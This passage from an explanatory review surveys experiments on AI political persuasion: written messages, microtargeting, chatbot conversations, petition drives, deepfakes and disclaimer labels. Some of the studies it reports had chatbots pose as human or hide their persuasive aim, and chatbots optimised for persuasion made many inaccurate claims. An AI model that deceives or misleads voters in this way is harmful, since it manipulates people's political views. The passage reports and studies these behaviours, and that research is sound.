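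Persuasiveness probably levelled off because the largest models' messages were already all legible, on topic and on the right side, which left no room to improve on those measures. Some of the smaller models wrote garbled text, strayed from the subject or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers controlled for these failures, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. They are tentative about this explanation, since something they did not measure could account for both competence and persuasiveness.

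Messages from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which anyone can download, were about as persuasive as those from commercial models, so a sponsor turned away by the big AI companies loses little persuasive power by using the smaller ones. No model significantly outperformed the ten human-written messages, which earlier research had already found persuasive.

All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones differ in more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any of their models to persuade, and they warn that their ceiling of roughly 12 points could be higher for models trained to do so. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) examines the effect of training by having people read texts on ten political topics from models at different stages of training.

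Other recent work suggests that AI may now be more persuasive than humans. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI outperformed people at writing donation appeals, across different levels of personalisation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. But the first study concerns charity and the second used chatbots, so neither overturns the 2024 result for a single political text.

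### Matching the message to the person

Researchers disagree about whether a separate AI-written message for every voter persuades any better than one good message for everybody.

Much of the evidence in favour of tailoring concerns personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) studied openness to experience, a trait that describes how much people prefer novelty to the familiar. They asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found ten political ads in Facebook's format, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two studies, with 440 and 804 people, used real ads that software had scored for their appeal to people high in openness. Two more, with about 800 people each, used ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for those low in it. Participants gave higher ratings to ads that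 suited their personality, although the result for GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance.

The differences were tiny. Each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people or ads vary) of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by about 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.07 or 0.08 for the real ads. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up, and calculate that good matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale. Nobody asked the participants whether they had changed their minds about a policy or a party. The researchers defend using ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions. That correlation is respectable, but many people could still rate an ad as persuasive without being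 swayed by it.

Some of the same researchers then tried to protect people with pop-ups warning that an ad might be targeting their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) gave the result in their paper's title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report on 1,788 paid online participants in seven small studies, mostly about consumer products such as iPhones and Nike trainers. For the political part, ChatGPT wrote speeches on climate change that appealed to different moral values, such as loyalty or fairness. In one study, 196 people read all five speeches and said how much, up to $100, they would donate to each politician. More liberal participants favoured the speeches that appealed to liberal values, but only by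 about $2 per standard deviation of ideology. In a stricter test, 320 people each read a single speech. They found it more persuasive if it matched their politics, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would give.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured attitudes instead, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 American participants first answered questions about themselves. For each person in one group, GPT-4 received between one and nine of those answers, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and wrote a message of about 200 words aimed at that person. Other groups read a message tailored to somebody with different characteristics, a generic GPT-4 message, or nothing. The table shows how far each kind of message moved people on the attitude scale, in percentage points, compared with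 reading nothing.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the gap could be due to chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so tailoring could still have helped, but by just under a point at most. Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader did not clearly help either. The messages had little visible effect on views about renewable energy, probably because so many participants already supported it.

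The NATO row is the most instructive. Tailored messages did almost 5 points better than wrongly tailored ones but almost 3 points worse than generic ones, so a researcher who made only one of these comparisons could have concluded either that microtargeting works or that it backfires, depending on which one they chose.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A hypothetical example shows why this happens. Suppose half of a town's voters are old and half are young, and a sponsor has three messages supporting a transport bill. A message about free bus passes raises support by 6 points among the old and 2 among the young. One about the cost of commuting raises it by 1 point among the old and 5 among the young. A dull one about traffic raises it by 2 points in both groups. The sponsor tailors its campaign by sending the bus pass message to the old and the commuting message to the young, for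 an average effect of 5.5 points. How much did tailoring add?

| Comparison (all effects made up) | Average effect of the alternative | Apparent gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 5.5 |
| The two tailored messages, swapped round | 1.5 | 4 |
| One of the three messages at random | 3 | 2.5 |
| Bus passes for everyone, the best single message | 4 | 1.5 |
| A new message about road safety that moves everyone by 6 | 6 | −0.5 |

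The tailored campaign is the same in every row. The first row shows only that the messages persuade. The fourth matters most to a campaign, because the realistic alternative to running fifty versions of an ad is running the single best one. The last row shows that tailoring can lose even when it matches every message to the right group, if a message with broad appeal is stronger.

Studies with demanding baselines also need much larger samples. Other things being equal, detecting a gain of 1.5 points takes about 13 times as many people as detecting one of 5.5 points. The studies that address the most useful question are therefore the most likely to find "no significant difference", even if tailoring helps a little.

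Simchon and colleagues compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, which corresponds to the second row. The political studies by Matz and colleagues did much the same. Another of their studies compared tailored ads with generic ones, but those ads were for trainers and a weekend in Rome. Hackenburg and Margetts used a harder baseline, a generic text that they confusingly call the "best message". GPT-4 wrote it from a prompt that contained nothing about the reader, and nobody had tested it against alternatives. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, every text except the neutral controls was tailored, so the design can compare models but cannot isolate the effect of tailoring.

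In 2022, Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues tested tailored political ads against the hardest realistic baseline, the single ad that performed best overall. They used ready-made video ads rather than AI-written text. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed ads for an immigration bill or for universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, then trained software on the responses to predict which ad would work best on whom. Over 5,000 new participants then saw the ad the software chose for them, a random ad, or the best overall ad. Choosing ads by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. Using more characteristics added nothing, and the advantage differed a lot between the two policies.

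Tappin's team and Hackenburg and Margetts tested different skills, so their results don't contradict each other. Tappin's software learned from thousands of real reactions, while GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, say, a religious 50-year-old nurse who votes Republican. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that it sometimes predicted badly, by writing for a stereotype that real members of the group find off-putting. Stafford thinks that young, progressive campaign staff also misjudge voters, by assuming that what works on them will work on swing voters. Targeting is therefore worthwhile when campaigns have tested what works. AI lets them produce many versions of a message cheaply, but they still have to pay for testing to find out which one to send, and most candidates for a state assembly can't test on 23,000 people.

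### The argument over which traits to use

Teeny and Matz offered another explanation in a published letter. They argued that Hackenburg and Margetts' messages were not personalised enough, and that the result was to be expected because the study used "simple sociodemographics" rather than rich psychological characteristics.

In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. Their own participants had barely noticed the tailoring. People who read a message tailored to them were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But they called the second point puzzling, because party, race and age strongly shape political opinions and are the data campaigns actually have. They also noted that they had measured attitude change in a large sample, which several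 of the opposing studies had not.

Hackenburg and Margetts make the stronger case about ordinary campaigns, since a state party can look up a voter's age but rarely has the results of a personality test. They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out that a company with much richer data would do better.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American experiments run in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers bringing their political views into the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, using either a generic message or one tailored to a long list of personal details, including income, religion, home town and ideology. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by a few percentage points along the scale, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could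 reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit. Argyle and colleagues also tested conversations, in which personalisation may work differently.

These results suggest that tailoring an AI-written text to a voter's demographics adds at most a point or two to its effect, and may add nothing. People rate a text slightly more highly when it matches their personality, but it is still unproven that such a text changes their opinion more than a good generic one would.

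### What happens outside the survey

Participants in these experiments have to look at the message. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the instructions told them to read carefully for at least 45 seconds, a long time to spend on one message on a phone. The median expert in Chen and colleagues' study expected an unskippable video ad to keep only 14% of its effect outside the survey. If the same were true of text, the 5.77-point average from the 24 models would shrink to 0.8 points. The effect of a skippable post would presumably be even smaller.

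Researchers also usually measure opinions within minutes, when the argument is still fresh, but voters may have weeks to forget it. The conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied in Britain lost most of their effect within months, and there is no obvious reason why the effect of a 200-word text would last longer. On the other hand, most participants read only one message, whereas a campaign can send many. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest that their estimate may be too low. However, testing a single message can't show whether more messages would add to the effect or just annoy people.

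The messages also don't name a sender, whereas a real ad usually names its sponsor. Argyle and colleagues left out any sign of which political group was speaking because earlier research suggested that strong group cues can stop people being persuaded. They did find that people became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the view in the message, but the candidate was imaginary and had no party label or record.

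In their experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to pose as human. Voters who know they are dealing with AI may resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of campaign contact by either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy, and thought less of the organisation behind it. They were judging a description of a conversation, so people may react less negatively to an AI-written leaflet.

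Finally, the experiments don't expose participants to opposing arguments. Someone who reads that the United States should tighten its border does not then see an ad from the other side or hear from a relative who disagrees. The closest real equivalent is an obscure ballot measure on which only one side has any money. In a contested Senate race, the same text would compete with months of advertising from both parties, and its readers may already have heard its best argument many times.

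## Experiments in which people talk with a persuasive AI

An ad or text message can invite voters to reply, and a chatbot can then carry on the conversation, as Convos' chatbot did in Wisconsin. Voters who reply often mention what bothers them about a candidate or policy, so the chatbot can answer that objection instead of guessing at it. A conversation also holds people's attention longer than a 200-word message and leaves room for far more arguments.

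Most experiments on conversations with persuasive AI work like those on written messages, except that participants chat by text with an AI that researchers have told to argue for one side. The control group chats about something harmless, such as recycling, or doesn't chat at all.

### Conversations, fixed messages and ads

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

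Some participants read a 200-word message from the same AI instead of talking with it. On a 100-point scale, conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a single message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. The conversations were therefore 41% and 52% more persuasive, which implies that each model's message moved opinions about 7 points, slightly more than the average in the earlier text experiments.

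Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation in their two American experiments. Their studies were large enough to detect a gain of 3 points, so sample size doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The topics might explain it, because most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times, while some of the 707 British issues were probably new to the people discussing them.

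Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, was no more persuasive than real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds. In August 2025, three of the same researchers repeated the comparison with newer models for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad. The chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, but that ad had failed to load, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier study. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

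The ad still had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect on views about tuition, and it took a minute or less. A typical conversation took seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the AI, so the ad may well have been more persuasive per minute of a voter's time.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

In the *Levers* experiments, larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. OpenAI had changed the later version's post-training, the stage after initial training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

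The researchers also tried training models to persuade. Teaching them to imitate successful conversations made almost no difference to how persuasive they were. Scoring several possible replies and sending the one rated most likely to persuade added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A sponsor with some technical skill therefore doesn't need a big AI company's permission or its best model to build a persuasive chatbot.

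Giving the AI information about the participant made little difference. It added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. This matches the weak results for tailored texts. But every chatbot tailors its replies to some extent by responding to what the person has just written, so the 0.43 points measure only the additional effect of personal data.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques that are well regarded among human campaigners did worse than just telling the AI to be persuasive. These included appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens at length and swaps personal stories with a voter.

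Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, training and instructions could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. The second figure, which newspapers like to quote, is a poor guide to what an ordinary campaign chatbot would do, because it describes the best combination in the study and the people with the most room to change their minds.

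### Candidates in real elections

People may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar policy than about a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with an AI supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the researchers told the AI to stay respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

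*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of traditional ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. People who already supported the candidate the chatbot argued for barely changed their views.

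The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points before the 2025 national elections, an effect that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, called "shockingly large". An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of 10 points or more. Americans had been forming opinions of Trump for nearly a decade by then, while few people in Massachusetts probably had settled views on psychedelics. That would explain both American results. It is harder to explain why Canadians and Poles were so much more open to persuasion about their own party leaders and candidates.

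A warmer feeling towards a candidate doesn't always change a vote. Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched when asked how they would vote that day, but added that intentions are not the same as votes (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Argyle, who was not involved in the research, told Science News that the chatbot makes people feel more warmly about the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

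### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI also competed against the best performers from an online persuasion tournament and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives each group's effect on opinion compared with a non-political chat, in points on a 100-point scale.

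| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

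The AI beat the debaters mostly because it wrote more and replied faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached group. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

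The setting may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, so the humans had to write every reply from scratch. A campaign volunteer with prepared answers could send much more. Humans may also do better in person, or with friends who already trust them. But the comparison is fair for text messages to strangers, which campaigns send in huge numbers.

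### Why facts persuade, and what happens to accuracy

Slowing the AI down also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (measuring claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 to 20 counts as much as from 20 to 40). In the *Levers* experiments, each extra claim was also associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues' chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

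Nobody knows exactly why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. That would help explain why personal data adds so little, since an AI that makes thirty points has less need to guess the right one. Another possibility is that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case without evaluating the claims.

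*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, however, found that the fact-heavy instruction from the *Levers* study cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to become slightly more persuasive. Across 4,790 conversations, opinions did not change more when the models used more sources and numbers, but they did change more when the models urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. The causation may be reversed in the second case, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already agreeing with it. The researchers also point out that forbidding a model to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make it worse at conversation generally.

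The experiment that slowed down the AI is the best evidence that volume matters, but it changed the length, speed and factual content of the messages at the same time. The number of claims is still the most convincing explanation for AI's advantage over humans. Even so, telling a given model to use more facts won't necessarily make it more persuasive.

Chatbots that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they tested against professional human fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims from the *Levers* conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed to provide more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

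The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the reason the chatbots persuade. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A sponsor therefore gains little from asking for lies, but one who asks for the most persuasive messages without caring whether they are true may still spread many falsehoods.

The most persuasive combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. A voter talking to the optimised chatbot would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also around 15 true ones instead of five. Whether that voter ends up better informed depends on whether they can tell the true claims from the false ones. The contest with the debaters suggests that they can't, because the share of false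 claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied to them.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern, according to Waldron. Rand suspects that the models are repeating their training data, because several studies have found right-leaning material online to be less accurate on average. The chatbots made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts, so a campaign using one could spread falsehoods without meaning to.

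The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may not be permanent. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the people they beat, while others were far less accurate. But accuracy wouldn't rule out manipulation. Rand notes that a chatbot can mislead with accurate claims by leaving things out, much as the ad about the invented senator's hospital vote did.

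### Petitions and donations

Campaigns also need people to sign petitions, donate and vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured some of these actions directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, either about a neutral topic or about a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the persuasive AI not to reveal its aim. To sign afterwards, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

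The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an extra 8 pence from their study bonus, which ranged from 50 pence to £4. They put slightly more effort into a dull clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but this result was not significant without the child poverty petition.

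The conversations that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, they compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to just over 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider.

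The results for facts are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Other strategies included helping people plan when and how they would act, and leading them through a series of small commitments. A mixture of all the approaches did best, adding 23.7 points. All eight increased signatures, so the choice of strategy mattered less for signatures than for opinions.

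The most likely explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation work on different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. People who already want the government to protect ancient trees have little need for more facts about them, but they haven't got round to signing, and a chatbot that asks them to sign now removes that obstacle. A study that measured only opinions would miss most of this effect, because these people already agreed.

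Facts can still help if they concern the action itself. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with human experts, an AI explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, increased donations by less than 7 pence.

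None of these experiments measured turnout, and voting takes much more effort than signing or donating did. Participants acted within minutes of the conversation, at a computer they were already using, and the money they donated came from a bonus the researchers had just given them. A voter has to remember the conversation days or weeks later and then go to a polling station or post a ballot.

### How long the effects last

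In the *Levers* study, conversations with GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of their original effect after a month. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. At these rates, a conversation that moved someone by 10 points in early October would still have an effect of 3 or 4 points at an early November election.

That is more than many researchers would have expected from a few minutes of text, but conversation may not be why the effect lasts. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, the chatbot kept 57% of its effect on the main measure after five weeks, and the three-minute video of a teacher kept 56%.

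Most of the effect fades over the following months. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the researchers found little left of the AI's effect and could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1, and those who had talked to the AI no longer donated detectably more than the control group. A campaign could start another conversation, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated chats add up or whether each chat only restores an effect that then fades again.

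### Who would talk to a campaign's chatbot

All of these studies paid people to take part. Because every group was paid, this doesn't invalidate the comparisons between chatbots, but it makes it hard to estimate from these results how large the effects would be in an election. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta ads.

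If one in a hundred voters replies to a campaign's text, as happened in Wisconsin, and the chatbot moves each person who replies by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who got the text is 0.1 points. Participants in the chatbot experiments also heard only one side, as did those in the experiments with written messages.

Knowing that the other party is an AI seems to offer little protection. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot pose as a human to some participants and identify itself as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Lin and colleagues' participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A more specific warning may protect people better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, of a notice explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade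 and that the models may then give biased or selective information. A campaign has no incentive to show such a notice, so someone else would have to provide it.

Chatbots changed opinions most among a candidate's opponents, who have the least reason to chat with that candidate's software. Supporters are more likely to reply, and although a chatbot has little to teach them, they are also the most likely to act when it asks. Campaigns may therefore find it more practical to use chatbots to get supporters to sign, donate and perhaps vote than to convert opponents.

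## Experiments with fabricated video and AI disclaimers

In experiments, many people rely on the evidence in a deepfake even when they know it is fake. They have no reason to, so a disclaimer should be much more useful on a deepfake than on an AI-written leaflet. Written messages and chatbots mostly give voters reasons, and an argument for a tighter border is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. A deepfake gives voters false evidence, such as a video of a senator accepting a bribe, which matters only if the senator really accepted one.

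### Deepfakes compared with other attacks

In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* (2021), Dobber and colleagues made a deepfake of a politician and tested it in an experiment with 278 people. Viewers thought less of him than a control group did, but no less of his party. The party's rating did fall among the people the researchers had designed the fake to offend. But this group was only part of a small sample, and the study did not test whether the same lie would have done as much damage in writing.

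In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger compared deepfake video with other forms of false news in an autumn 2020 experiment with 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others included an ordinary attack ad or no false story. The video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

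The deepfake made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the attack ad or the fake audio or text did. The attack ad is the most useful comparison for a campaign because it is the lawful alternative. If a deepfake does no more damage than an ordinary attack ad, its sponsor gains little and risks a scandal.

Video fakes have improved a lot since 2020. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a more recent study of false memories. In that study, 6% of participants who read about an invented event later "remembered" it. The share rose to 14% with audio and video deepfakes, and to 25% with a better deepfake from a paid service. The deepfakes had a modest influence on political attitudes for one of the two stories and none for the other.

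Two other studies tested videos made with generative AI. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor playing a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. They also used software to make a deepfake of the same confession from only a three-minute clip of the actor telling an unrelated story. British participants who got no warning found the deepfake about as convincing as the real video. Of those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% concluded from it that she had eaten meat, compared with 83.3% of those who saw the real video.

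Spearing, Norgard and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults each for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Everyone read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman claims to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The clip made people much more likely to think Whittaker was guilty. But neither experiment compared the deepfake with a written version of the same claim, so Barari and colleagues' finding that video is no worse than text has still not been properly retested with current technology.

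Both experiments also used invented people. Voters know far more about a famous senator, which makes some lies harder to tell. In another task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight political clips. While 89% recognised a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation as fake, only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. Lucas draws the hopeful conclusion that the more scandalous a deepfake is, the fewer people will believe it. If so, the most useful fakes for a campaign may be slightly embarrassing ones, like the video in which Jon Ossoff appears to say he has only seen a farm on Instagram.

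Few people can identify a good fake by looking. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British test in which participants had to pick the deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

### Noticing a disclaimer and believing it

Scott Brennen of New York University told NPR that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads (Jackson, 2026). Experiments on warnings usually avoid this problem by making them impossible to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video, and they acknowledge that a subtler warning would probably have less effect.

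People believe a misleading image a little less when they see a label on it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts containing AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A label describing the image as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, the strongest label stated that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people, and it reduced belief by 0.34.

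Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. That makes sense, because people also share things that are funny or that annoy the other side. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) came to a similar conclusion.

AI labels may have no effect on how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points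 on a 100-point scale, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The AI label also did not make people judge the message less accurate.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds. An argument for paying student athletes is no less sound because a machine wrote it, so readers had no strong reason to discount it. They might have reacted differently to a label without the word "expert", or to a message from a candidate they disliked. Still, the experiment suggests that disclaimers on AI-written emails and leaflets would inform voters without making them less likely to be persuaded.

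### Knowing that a clip is fake and being moved by it

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether viewers discount what they see in a deepfake when warned that it is one. Their video showed a fictional American official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. They made it by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. In the larger of their two American experiments, with 275 people, some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

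| Warning before the deepfake | Average guilt rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| General reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Statement that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Control group (confession inaudible) | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed just over 60% of the deepfake's effect, but almost half of the people who read it still relied on the video to judge the man guilty. Some of them may not have believed the warning. In the other American experiment, however, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 people who had read the warning and agreed that the video was fake. More than half of them still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

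One of several possible reasons for this is that the participants were playing along. The official was fictional, so they may have treated whether he took the bribe as a question about the story, just as people watching a film can consider a character guilty of murder while knowing the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. If participants were playing along, the result would be a poor guide to how people treat a fake video of a real senator.

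People may judge the claim separately from the clip. A fake video can contain a true accusation, as when the Senate Republicans' campaign arm showed an AI-generated James Talarico reciting posts that the real Talarico had written. Viewers who see an "AI-generated" label learn how the clip was made, but not whether the person did what it shows. To address this, Spearing and colleagues added that the content was "likely to be false", but participants still thought Whittaker more guilty than people who had not seen the clip did.

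Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaving a gap in a story. A warning discredits viewers' answer to who was driving the car without supplying another, so they keep using the one they have. If so, an accusation about an unsolved event would be especially hard to undo, and the best correction would be to explain what really happened, which an accused politician often can't do.

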